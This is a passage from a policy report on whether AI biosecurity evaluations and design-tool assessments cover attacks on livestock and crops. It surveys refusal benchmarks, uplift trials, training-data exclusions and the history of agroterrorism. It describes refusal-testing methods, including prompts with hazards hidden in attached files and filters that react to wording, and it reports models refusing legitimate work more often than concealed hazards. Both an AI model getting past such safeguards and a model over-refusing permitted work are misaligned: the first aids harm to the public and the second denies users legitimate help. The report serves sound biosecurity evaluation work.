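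*BioTIER* has one theme, with nine prompts, about laboratory animals that reproduce severe human diseases, so the animal is a substitute for a human patient. Two other themes cover agricultural pathogens in their own right.

Much of the benchmark is harder to classify. Three themes, totaling 56 prompts, specify pathogens that infect mammals, which could mean cattle or people. Another eight prompts concern avian influenza. The US Department of Agriculture lists it as an animal disease, but a tester may well have included it for fear of a human pandemic.

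### What the system cards add

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. For biology, most cards combine the shared question sets with the company's own tests and end in a single rating. OpenAI gives one rating for biological and chemical capability together, so a High rating doesn't show whether a model could help cause an epidemic in people or in livestock. The published test titles for its latest models don't mention farm diseases.

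Judging by the summary in *BioTIER*, the other two companies' cards, for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), work in much the same way. Both models now have successors. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons, but judged it below the CB-2 threshold for novel ones. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN weapons. The slightly older Gemini 3 Pro had reached an alert threshold, which is an early warning. None of these judgements is broken down by host.

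Anthropic also runs trials in which people plan a whole project, which is closer to a real attack than a set of separate questions. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a "catastrophic biological scenario". Those with access to the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable.

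The word "catastrophic" does not specify the victim, but graders can give marks only for the scenario that Anthropic sets. A trial like this could measure help with an attack on livestock if Anthropic wrote a scenario for one. The result for a human epidemic would not automatically apply to livestock, since a biologist would need different knowledge to plan each attack.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework

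Question sets about laboratory work skip the stage at which an attacker decides whom or what to attack. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) include this stage in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They argue that existing benchmarks leave out the parts of an attack that aren't strictly biological, such as choosing a target, and include too little about attackers with modest skills.

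Their framework is a hierarchy that divides a biological attack into 9 categories of activity, the categories into 27 elements, and the elements into 117 tasks. Each task has queries, which are questions that an attacker might need to answer. Ten biosecurity experts helped draw up the upper levels. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 queries. The researchers removed those that were easy to answer without AI, duplicated others or applied to terrorism in general, which left 1,361. They planned later work to turn these into prompts for testing models.

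Target selection is one of the nine categories, with 2 elements, 7 tasks and 91 queries, or about 7% of the total. An earlier category covers the attacker's objectives, and Ackerman and colleagues give casualties, disruption and government reaction as examples of immediate aims. Only casualties require human victims, since an epidemic among cattle could cause both disruption and a government reaction.

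However, the public version lists no animal, crop or food target, and none of its objectives is specific to agriculture. The full framework may include some, because the researchers share the task list and the details of four categories only with vetted users. Their published sample of expert affiliations includes the FBI, the White House science office and a school of public health, but no agricultural or veterinary body. Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that led the work, also conducted the later study with Amazon that accepted only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties.

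The pilot covers only bacteria, so it would miss viral diseases such as foot-and-mouth even if every target were a farm. Ackerman and colleagues plan to extend it to viruses and other agents. Their test would be the easiest of these to adapt to agriculture because it already treats the choice of target as a separate step that evaluators can examine.

### Tests that include farm diseases

A search of arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, found no published test of whether a language model can help someone attack crops or livestock. The search did not cover medical databases, news coverage or the wider web, and companies may have run such tests without publishing them. It did find *BioTIER*, which explicitly includes agricultural diseases in its design.

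Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144, which are about harmless biology. SecureBio divides the 398 into topics that could lead to catastrophe and less dangerous topics that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The catastrophe set includes a theme on "high-impact" agricultural pathogens, with 11 prompts, and the less dangerous set includes one on "medium-impact" agricultural pathogens, with nine. So at least one group of biosecurity specialists considers some farm diseases dangerous enough to group with pandemic agents. The paper doesn't explain what unit of harm, if any, SecureBio used to make that decision.

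Farm diseases also appear under other themes. SecureBio tags the 174 prompts that concern agents on the government control lists. Going by the paper's appendix, 47 of these concern agents that the US agriculture department lists as threats only to animals (35) or plants (12). None of the 11 high-impact prompts has the tag, so the two groups together make up 58 prompts. That is about 15% of the prompts a model should refuse, or 13% without the avian influenza prompts. Another 25 prompts concern listed agents that threaten both people and animals.

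SecureBio ran the full benchmark on 52 models between April and July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Results can also change quickly. When SecureBio retested four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15.

SecureBio's published results don't show how models respond to questions about farm diseases, because the results for each theme appear under a code instead of the theme's name. This is a sensible precaution against advertising gaps in the safeguards, but it means that only SecureBio, and perhaps the developers, know whether the protections are as strong for agricultural knowledge as for knowledge of human pathogens. Even that comparison would measure willingness to answer rather than ability, because the graders check whether a response contains what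 the user asked for, not whether it is correct.

A second refusal benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), includes plant biology but does not score it separately. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks for AI agents. In 46 of the tasks, the request looks ordinary but an attached file contains a hidden hazard. The other 61 are legitimate analyses based on published research.

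Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 set-ups, most of which refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from filters that screen a request before the model can reason about it, and the researchers conclude that these filters mainly react to suspicious wording. It is unknown whether terms for crop and livestock disease trigger the filters as readily as terms for human disease.

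Benchmarks on agriculture already exist, so the lack of capability tests isn't due to difficulty in writing questions about it. *AgriEval* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,183 questions on plant diseases and 774 on veterinary medicine. *AgriGPT* (2025) introduces another benchmark, with 12,780 items across nine agricultural domains. Both measure whether a model would be useful to farmers and agronomists. A good score shows that the model knows about farm diseases, but it is weak evidence that the model could help someone cause one.

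| Test | Format and size | Written by | Host in the stated scope | Animal or plant disease as a harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 279 troubleshooting questions, 172 with images | Virology experts | None named | None stated |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | People | Out of scope |
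| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | Academics and consultants | Mainly people | None stated |
| LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA | 82 multiple-choice questions in one version | Laurent and colleagues | None named | None; measures usefulness |
| Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework | 1,361 queries under 117 tasks | Seven experts and eight non-experts | None named; bacteria only | None in the public version |
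| *BioTIER* | 542 prompts that test refusal | 15 specialists | People, animals and plants | 20 prompts in agricultural themes, others elsewhere |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 107 tasks that test refusal | 14 experts | Several, including plants | No separate result |

### Trials with novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran an uplift trial with computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, reports that the novices with language models did better than trained experts on several of the benchmarks.

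The gain was much smaller when novices had to do the work by hand. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had no teacher or written procedures, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

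The trial modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. It used human cells and, in place of a human pathogen, a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants had five tasks, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

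So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they calculate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

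The researchers also read the participants' conversations with the models. People got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with the DNA task, for which the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a picture of healthy cells teaches a beginner more than a description does.

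Participants in the trial could use models including OpenAI's o3. Before the trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Access to a model that scored very well on virology questions therefore did not make beginners competent in the laboratory. There is no obvious reason to expect scores on questions about livestock disease to predict practical success any better. However, the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

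The trial provides some indirect evidence about animal disease. Work on animal viruses also involves pipetting, sterile technique and growing cells, so a model that helps beginners with these skills would probably help them regardless of which mammal the virus infects. The evidence is weaker for plant disease, because work on a fungus that attacks wheat doesn't involve human cells, and none of the five tasks involved handling plants. The estimate of 1.4 applies to typical tasks in building viruses, and Hong and colleagues don't extend it to other kinds of biology.

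They also left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory, choosing a target and planning an attack. The trial therefore helps estimate one part of P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for an attacker whose main obstacle is laboratory work with viruses. The 5.2% and 6.6% figures would be of little use in estimating the chances of someone who wanted to harm farming if that person faced different obstacles.

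## Which hosts and harms the assessments of biological design tools cover

Published assessments of biological design tools mostly classify a tool by what it does, such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will change, with little regard for which organisms it works on. None of the main assessments defines a measure of financial loss. One list of worrying capabilities names outbreaks among animals and plants as harms to prevent, but its highest-priority entries mostly describe human disease. The choice of host affects results more for design tools than for language models, because a design tool's abilities depend heavily on the organisms in its training data.

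### How training data shapes a design tool

A language model learns about farm diseases from text, while a biological design tool learns from data on the molecules themselves. A genome model, for example, treats DNA as a long string of four letters and is trained to predict the next letter from the ones before it. A protein model may be trained to fill gaps in a string of 20 kinds of amino acid. To do this well, the model has to learn patterns that evolution left in the data, such as which parts of a protein can vary and which almost never change.

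Developers can measure how well a genome model knows a group of organisms by its perplexity on their DNA:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln pᵢ)

L is the number of letters in the sequence, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter at position i. A model that gives all four letters equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives the correct letter a probability of 1 at every position has a perplexity of 1. The same model can have a perplexity near 4 on one group of organisms and well below 4 on another.

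Some of these patterns hold across all life, while others are specific to one family of viruses or plants, so a model tends to do best on sequences similar to many in its training set. That set may contain a host's genome, the genomes of the pathogens that infect it, or both. AgroNT, a model published in 2024, was trained on the genomes of 48 plant species, so it learned patterns from crops but not from the viruses that infect them.

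Research on crops and livestock is an ordinary use of these tools. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper on reviewing such models' risks and benefits, lists agriculture alongside human health and the environment among the fields that should gain from them. Someone designing a cattle vaccine needs a tool that covers cattle viruses. Removing knowledge of livestock disease from a tool for veterinary research could therefore defeat its purpose, whereas hazardous knowledge can be removed from a chatbot with little effect on most of its users.

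### Assessments that start from epidemics

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a detailed assessment of biological design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Their committee had to examine how tools trained on biological data might affect the design of transmissible agents with "epidemic- or pandemic-scale consequences". Read literally, this task could include an epidemic among cattle. The committee chose to also consider agents with more local effects, but left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

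It looked at three harmful applications, in order of difficulty, and the National Academies reached a different conclusion on each:

- Existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local.
- They might be able to model some features linked to how severe a disease is, but too little data existed to model the whole process well.
- No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that would let someone train one.

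The 16 AI-assisted viruses from Stanford and the Arc Institute soon made it necessary to qualify the conclusion about new viruses. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports concern that similar approaches might work for small viruses with pandemic potential. But those 16 viruses infect bacteria, and the models were trained on viruses of the same kind. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI can help design viruses that infect people, cattle or wheat, especially if the model was not trained on their sequences.

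The National Academies mention animals and plants briefly in the introduction to their study. They cite an estimate that more than 320,000 viruses in nature could infect people, then add that this leaves out threats to other animals and to plants, "which could be devastating to the economy". The remark is about natural disease, and the summary of findings doesn't discuss it.

The committee's main proposal would nevertheless suit agriculture well. The committee regards the availability of good data as the leading indicator of what AI will be able to do, and recommends an "if-then" strategy: if researchers assemble a certain dataset, then the government should watch for the ability that the dataset makes possible. One of its examples is data that link the family trees of viruses to records of how they spread, which could come from farms as easily as from hospitals. However, the National Academies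 assign this monitoring to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed). They mention the Department of Agriculture only in connection with disease research and surveillance, although it is the department most likely to notice a new dataset on animal disease.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) says evaluators should begin with abilities that could lead to human pandemics or to "similar pandemic-like events in animals, plants or the environment". It argues that toxins and diseases that do not spread are self-limiting, whereas a spreading disease can overwhelm health systems and force severe containment measures. Much of this also applies to livestock and crop epidemics, which spread and require containment.

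Pannu and colleagues took their categories from the 2024 US policy on high-risk research and matched each with examples of what AI might do. The general category has nine entries. Three mention veterinary pathogens or treatments, and none mentions plants, although several are broad enough to include them. The stricter category has four entries, of which three specify humans and the fourth concerns pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for the stricter category first, arguing that it could contribute to pandemics in people, animals or plants. But a tester who followed the four entries as written would produce a test about human disease, a restriction that comes from the policy itself.

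Pannu and colleagues want to prevent large-scale harm to the public, but they set no minimum death toll or financial loss. An evaluator could therefore count a ruined harvest, but would have to decide how large a loss qualifies.

### Scoring the tools that already exist

Testers can ask a chatbot dangerous questions and grade the answers, but checking a design tool's output may require making what it designed. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that designing a novel virus and testing its virulence would probably be too dangerous and costly. It suggests that governments instead survey the scientific literature regularly for evidence of what existing tools can do.

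*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index of these tools. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment. They scored each one on the capabilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the two scores.

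RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, which indicates high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria adds that more than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight) are open source. Their developers can't recall them or effectively restrict who uses them.

None of the criteria in Zakaria's presentation concerns non-human hosts or economic harm. The categories describe functions, such as protein engineering, genome design and vaccine design. One category is predicting host-pathogen interactions, but the presentation does not specify the host. A tool for designing poultry vaccines could fit the vaccine category and might receive a Red rating if the assessors judged its abilities regardless of species. However, RAND's example of a worrying function is predicting mutations that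 could help "pandemic pathogens" escape immunity, which suggests that the researchers were thinking of human disease.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that RAND's index does not name the finalists. This is a reasonable precaution, like SecureBio's coding of its refusal results, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 57 tools was built for work on crops or livestock.

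The lack of an economic criterion is easier to defend. In the expected-harm formula, a tool's capabilities mainly affect P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and its availability may affect N, the number of attempts. The presentation lists no criterion for H, the harm per success, so it favours neither deaths nor dollars as the unit. Turning a Red rating into an estimate of risk would require a separate value of H for each host.

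RAND plans to replace the one-off index with an observatory that tracks new tools continuously. The observatory is meant to identify "tools, sectors, and geographic clusters" that deserve closer scrutiny. RAND does not list the sectors, but agriculture could be one of them. RAND will also offer developers a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its characteristics and how they plan to release it.

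### Tools operated by language models

Biological design tools usually require expertise, but a language model that can run software for a user may reduce how much the user needs. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that compared companies' thresholds, considers this combination in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026). The brief focuses on tools that contribute substantially to biological design, engineering, optimisation or the planning of experiments. One of the two broad risks it identifies is that general AI systems will let people with less expertise use these tools.

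The brief defines its scope by function, so it would cover tools for redesigning livestock viruses just as it would those for human viruses. It largely excludes tools for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control. This would rule out a program that identifies crop diseases from photographs, which seems reasonable because recognising a disease is very different from designing one.

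In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models web access and asked which biological tool would suit a given function. Many scored around 80%, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic project instead of only a function. The researchers then had the models operate two tools, one that predicts whether changes to a virus would help it escape immunity, and ESM3, which designs proteins. The targets were proteins from viruses that infect people and, as a proxy, a harmless fluorescent protein.

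The models could often operate the tools, but most could not do so consistently, and their reliability depended on the protein. All the viral proteins came from viruses that infect people, so this variation does not show that the host matters. Lee and colleagues trace many of the failures to mistakes in handling data and working without supervision, which could occur with a protein from any organism. Giving the models more biological detail did not reliably help. At this early stage, evaluators may learn more from a general test of whether a model can operate scientific software than from a test of its knowledge of a particular host.

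Closed models frequently declined to answer or carry out tasks, particularly when viral proteins were involved. These case studies do not address whether the models would refuse as often for a virus that infects only cattle, so refusals could still differ by host.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers try to make a design tool safer by leaving certain pathogens out of its training data. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a genome model, on DNA from every major branch of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion therefore covers viruses of people, livestock and crops, but not viruses that infect bacteria. It also does not cover bacteria or fungi that cause disease, whatever the host.

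*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how EvolutionaryScale removed protein sequences unique to viruses, along with sequences from the US select agent list, for the version of ESM3 it released openly. Because the Department of Agriculture contributes to that list, the exclusion covers animal and plant agents as well as human ones. It also covers bacteria and toxins that the Evo 2 exclusion would miss, but only those on the list.

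So both exclusions cover more hosts than most of the assessments do, possibly because a developer can filter a database by biological classification or by an official list without deciding which diseases would do the most harm.

Evo 2's developers found that the model had high perplexity on the viruses they had left out, which means it had learned little about them. They also tested how well it could predict the effects of mutations. Pannu and colleagues note that the developers did this by adapting ProteinGym, a benchmark that compares a model's predictions with laboratory measurements. Evo 2 did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect people. This is evidence that the exclusion worked for human viruses, but confirming it directly for other hosts would require a protein test on livestock or crop viruses. Hayes and colleagues reported that the open version of ESM3 got worse at predicting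 the effects of changes to viral proteins but remained about as good with other proteins.

Both sets of results came from the developers. In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. Wei, Che and colleagues published one later that year. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that the missing ability could sometimes return after a model's release, and concluded that exclusion may not be enough by itself. Evo 2's developers had warned that later changes to the model could weaken the safeguard.

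Excluding viral data from training also hinders legitimate users. A veterinary researcher designing a vaccine against a pig virus gets less help from a model trained without data on such viruses. Developers who consider only human pandemics might therefore restore the livestock data. The model would then need a new evaluation, which could miss the change if it used only human viruses.

### Whether one general measure is enough

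A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. The rule applied equally to models of plant genomes and models of human viruses. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Pannu and colleagues make a better case for general tests. They want evaluations to be "pathogen-agnostic". Such a test measures an ability, such as predicting how well a pathogen will spread, and isn't tied to a list of named diseases. They argue that lists go out of date and can give officials a false sense of security. Modern biotechnology also combines parts from many organisms, so a pathogen's name may reveal little about the danger. If design ability is mostly one general skill, testers could measure it on harmless proteins and apply the result to every host.

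The evidence on training data is a reason not to assume that a model's overall score reflects its performance on viruses. Excluding viruses from the training data can work only if a model's ability with a group of organisms depends on having seen that group or something similar. In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 proteins, 20 of them viral, a model's predictions might have an average correlation with laboratory results of 0.50 for the 180 other proteins and zero for the viral ones. The overall average would be 0.45, which looks respectable even though the model's predictions for viral proteins are useless.

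A general score or a test on human pathogens can also understate a tool's ability with animal viruses. For example, a tool trained for livestock vaccine research might have a mediocre average score and do badly on human viruses, yet do very well on the viruses of cattle and pigs.

Wei and colleagues' finding complicates this argument. If a model can regain its missing ability fairly easily, much of that ability must come from general knowledge of biology. A general score may then be a better guide than separate scores to what a model could do after someone modifies it, though separate scores are better for judging the model as released. The separate scores therefore matter more for a model that stays on its developer's servers, while evaluators need both kinds for an open model.

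Testers could report a separate score for each of several groups of organisms, without giving up pathogen-agnostic tests, by setting the same task with harmless sequences from each group. ProteinGym already reports results separately for human, other eukaryotic, bacterial and viral proteins. Dividing the viral proteins further by whether the virus infects people, animals or plants would require enough laboratory measurements for each host. These measurements are likely to be scarcest for farm diseases because so much virology concerns human health.

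One could also argue for testing human pathogens first. A newly designed human virus could be especially deadly because nobody would be immune to it. A novel livestock disease might add little to the financial loss, because importing countries already close their markets over known ones. If so, design tools increase the possible deaths from human disease more than the possible losses from animal disease. But this is a guess about H, which none of these assessments estimates for any host.

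## What agroterrorism threat assessment says about actors, motives and skill

Analysts of agroterrorism have argued for decades that an attack on farming takes less skill than a biological attack on people. Yet governments ran nearly all the known programmes to develop such attacks, and confirmed attacks on animals or crops by anyone else are extremely rare. The most likely reason is that few people have wanted to carry one out, although the evidence is limited. If so, AI systems that teach skills would add less to this risk than to the risk of a human epidemic.

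### How analysts build a threat assessment

A threat assessment usually has four parts: intent (whether anyone wants to carry out an attack), capability (whether they could), vulnerability (how exposed the target is) and consequence (how much harm would follow). In the expected-harm formula, intent mainly affects N, the number of attempts. Capability and vulnerability together affect P, the chance of success, and consequence is H. The parts influence each other, because people are more likely to attempt something they believe they can do.

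Chalk (2004), in *Hitting America's Soft Underbelly*, assessed the threat to American livestock and food for the US Department of Defense. He interviewed officials and academics, listed weak points in farming and food production, and asked what abilities an attacker would need to exploit them. He compared those abilities with the ones needed for a biological attack on people. To judge the consequences, he studied disasters abroad and rated their seriousness by their effects on public health, the economy and political stability.

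Chalk started from vulnerability and turned to intent only near the end, when he asked why terrorists had not already attacked farms. He warned that vulnerability is not the same as risk, and that many of the judgements involved cannot be checked against real events. Evaluations of AI systems, by contrast, measure capability in detail but usually assume both the attacker's intent and the target's exposure.

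An assessment for agriculture differs from one for people in all four parts, most clearly in consequence. Hugh-Jones (2002) writes in *Agricultural Bioterrorism* that any human deaths from an attack on agriculture would at worst be coincidental. Capability differs because many animal diseases, and nearly all crop diseases, pose little danger to the attacker. Vulnerability depends less on hospitals and vaccines and more on how quickly farmers report disease, and they may hesitate to report it if they fear losing their herds without compensation.

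Intent is harder to compare. Chalk expects governments to respond less harshly to dead cattle than to thousands of dead civilians, which removes one deterrent. A person who would never commit mass murder might also be willing to damage an industry. But someone who wants to kill people or create a spectacle has little reason to attack a farm.

### What governments did

Chalk mentions six states that worked on animal diseases as weapons during the twentieth century.

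| State | Period | Work that Chalk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | First World War | A campaign against horses, mules and other animals supporting the Allied war effort |
| Britain | Second World War | Experiments with anthrax as a weapon against German cattle |
| United States | Until 1969 | Field tests with two livestock diseases |
| Soviet Union | Cold War | Work on several diseases, including foot-and-mouth and rinderpest |
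| South Africa | Apartheid years | Two livestock diseases prepared for use in Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe |
| Iraq | Before the 1991 Gulf War | Two animal diseases, one of which may have been a stand-in for smallpox |

His list covers only animals, but some governments also worked on weapons against crops. He cites a 1997 article by Simon Whitby and Paul Rogers about such programmes in Iraq and the United States.

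Most of these programmes led to research, tests or stockpiles, with little or no confirmed use. Germany is the main exception, since historians generally accept that its agents infected animals intended for the Allies. Other alleged attacks remain unproven. According to Chalk, Fidel Castro accused the United States 12 times between 1964 and 1967 of using viruses and insects to harm the Cuban economy. He later claimed that somebody had deliberately introduced livestock diseases into Cuba at least six times between 1971 and 1985. Chalk reports these accusations without endorsing them. Including them all would greatly increase the count of state attacks.

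The programmes show that several governments thought animal and crop diseases had military value. They are poor evidence of what an individual could do, because the governments had trained scientists, laboratories and years of time. A state with its own specialists would probably gain less from a chatbot than a novice would, although it might gain more from a biological design tool.

### What individuals and groups did

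Chalk counts only 12 documented cases between 1912 and the early 2000s in which non-state attackers used a biological agent to infect livestock or contaminate food. His table draws on a casebook by the historian Seth Carus and a study by Henry Parker, and lists two threats separately from the 12 confirmed uses. Chalk considers only two of the 12 terrorist in nature: the Rajneeshee cult's contamination of salad bars in Oregon in 1984 and the Mau Mau insurgents' poisoning of livestock in Kenya in 1952.

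Only one of the 12 cases was an attack on farming. Ten involved poisoning people through their food, and in another, New Zealand farmers spread a virus among wild rabbits, which are a pest there. In the remaining case, the Mau Mau in Kenya used a plant toxin rather than a disease. So if agroterrorism has to involve an animal or plant disease, the table contains no confirmed case.

The two threats, both from 1984, also came nowhere near causing an epidemic. An Australian prisoner threatened to introduce foot-and-mouth disease, but nobody confirmed that he had the virus. Two Canadians did have a pathogen, but they planned to kill a racehorse for insurance fraud.

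The list of perpetrators gives a little evidence about skill. In eight of the ten food poisonings, the alleged perpetrator had a background in medicine, pharmacy or laboratory work. As far as the table shows, neither of the two animal cases depended on such training. This fits the idea that harming animals takes less skill, but two cases are very few. Doctors and laboratory workers may also appear so often because they had access to dangerous agents, rather than because other people lacked the knowledge.

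The motives were mostly personal. Victims included one perpetrator's estranged husband and another's former roommate, and the motive for the racehorse plot was money. None of the perpetrators seems to have wanted to disrupt a national economy.

Larger datasets differ in what they include. In *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, Tucker (1999) analysed a Monterey Institute of International Studies database of 415 chemical and biological incidents since 1900, separating terrorist events from criminal ones. The institute's *2000 WMD Terrorism Chronology* (Pate, Ackerman and McCloud, 2001) also includes radiological and nuclear materials. It covers cases from 2000 in which somebody acquired a material, threatened to use it or used it, as well as hoaxes and pranks.

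Totals that include hoaxes are useful for tracking public interest in these weapons or police workload. But analysts cannot use them to measure how often people attack farms, because a prank letter counts as much as a real outbreak.

Authors also disagree about doubtful cases. Kiesel (2020), in *Reaping What You Sow*, states as fact that a group calling itself the Breeders spread Mediterranean fruit flies in 1989. California had an unusually large number of the flies that year, and officials suspected that somebody had released some of them, but nobody was arrested and it remains unclear whether the group had any flies. Chalk's table omits the case. Kiesel also cites the Ku Klux Klan's poisoning of water for the cattle of Black Muslim farmers in Alabama in the 1970s. Neither example involves an animal or plant disease.

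The record may also omit attacks, because a deliberate outbreak can look natural. Terrorists who want publicity have a reason to claim responsibility, so any missing cases are more likely to be the work of states, criminals or people with a private grudge.

### The *Fusarium* case at the University of Michigan

An American prosecution shows how easily a case can enter the debate about agroterrorism without evidence of an attack. In June 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Chinese scientists, Yunqing Jian and her boyfriend Zunyong Liu, over *Fusarium graminearum*, a fungus that causes disease in wheat, barley, maize and rice. According to Confino (2025), officers at Detroit's airport had caught Liu the year before with four samples of the fungus, which requires a permit to bring into the country. Jian worked in a laboratory at the University of Michigan.

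The Washington Examiner's *Chinese scientist to be deported after pleading guilty in fungus smuggling case* reports that the original charges were conspiracy, smuggling, false statements and visa fraud. *Pathogen Smuggling Plea Deal in Works* (Neeley, 2025) lists the formal charges of 17 September as conspiracy to smuggle, smuggling and making false statements. Prosecutors did not charge Jian with a biological weapons offence, although the federal law on such weapons covers plant diseases and the Justice Department noted that scientific literature classifies the fungus as a "potential agroterrorism weapon".

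Jian pleaded guilty on 12 November to smuggling and lying to the FBI, according to Food Manufacturing's *What Is Fusarium Graminearum*. Prosecutors had asked for two years in prison. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the judge sentenced her to the five months she had already served, calling the case "very strange" and Jian an "incredibly accomplished researcher". Eight days after the plea, *Chinese National Admits to Smuggling* (Neeley, 2025) reported that she had left the country.

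According to the Department of Justice, Liu brought in the fungus to study it in the laboratory where Jian worked. In the same announcement, however, the US attorney warned of "potentially catastrophic biomaterials" and "secret biological threats from China". Neither the charges nor the plea establishes that anyone planned to release the fungus.

The fungus also already occurs in the East and Upper Midwest of the United States, and scientists have studied it for decades, according to an earlier report from Michigan Public (2025). This weakens the idea that the samples would have given an attacker something otherwise unavailable, although smuggling them could still be harmful because a foreign strain can differ from the local ones. In a separate case involving another Chinese scientist and the same university, a judge concluded that the undeclared material was "not a threat at all".

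A dataset of confirmed attacks would exclude Jian's case. One that also counts illegal acquisition of biological material might include it, and a reader who saw only the total could mistake it for evidence of hostile intent. The case also provides no evidence about whether novices could attack crops, since both scientists were already trained in the field.

Concern about hostile states has nevertheless affected policy. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Farms Are a Front in the New Cold War*, which treats farm security as part of the rivalry with China, reports that in February 2026 the US Department of Agriculture signed an agreement with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and gained a new office for research and economic security. These measures may be sensible, but they aren't evidence that anyone has planned an attack.

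### Why analysts think the skill barrier is low

The best-known statement of the low-skill view is *Biological Attack on Agriculture: Low-Tech, High-Impact Bioterrorism* by Wheelis, Casagrande and Madden (2002). They argue that attacks on livestock or crops would be unlikely to cause terror, but would be much easier to carry out than attacks on people and could have serious economic consequences.

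Chalk reaches a similar conclusion for livestock. He argues that an attacker could choose among many diseases, would often run no risk of infection, and could rely on a contagious disease to spread between animals. In his view, an attack on livestock therefore avoids some of the obstacles that make a biological attack on people difficult. The Vindicator's *Attack on food supply would be relatively easy, researchers say* reports that Harley Moon, who chaired a National Research Council committee on the subject, also described the threat to American agriculture as major.

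Mackelprang and Friedman (2022), in *Agricultural Crop Security*, agree that people who attack crops would face relatively little danger to their own health, but they are also concerned that modern biotechnology could help a "well-trained" attacker make a plant disease more severe. The skill barrier can therefore be low for known diseases and high for modified ones. Sandbrink draws a similar distinction between language models and design tools.

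These are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them the way Hong and colleagues tested novices in the laboratory. They are also mostly comparisons, and an attack on livestock could be easier than an attack on people but still beyond most of those who might try it. If one person in 10,000 could cause a human epidemic and one in 100 could cause an epidemic among cattle, a hundred times as many people could carry out the attack on cattle, but 99% of people would still fail.

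The evidence has not improved much. A July 2026 literature review by the National Security Policy Center still relies partly on Chalk's study and a 2005 Congressional Research Service report, although farming, disease surveillance and biotechnology have all changed since those were published.

### Why there have been so few attacks

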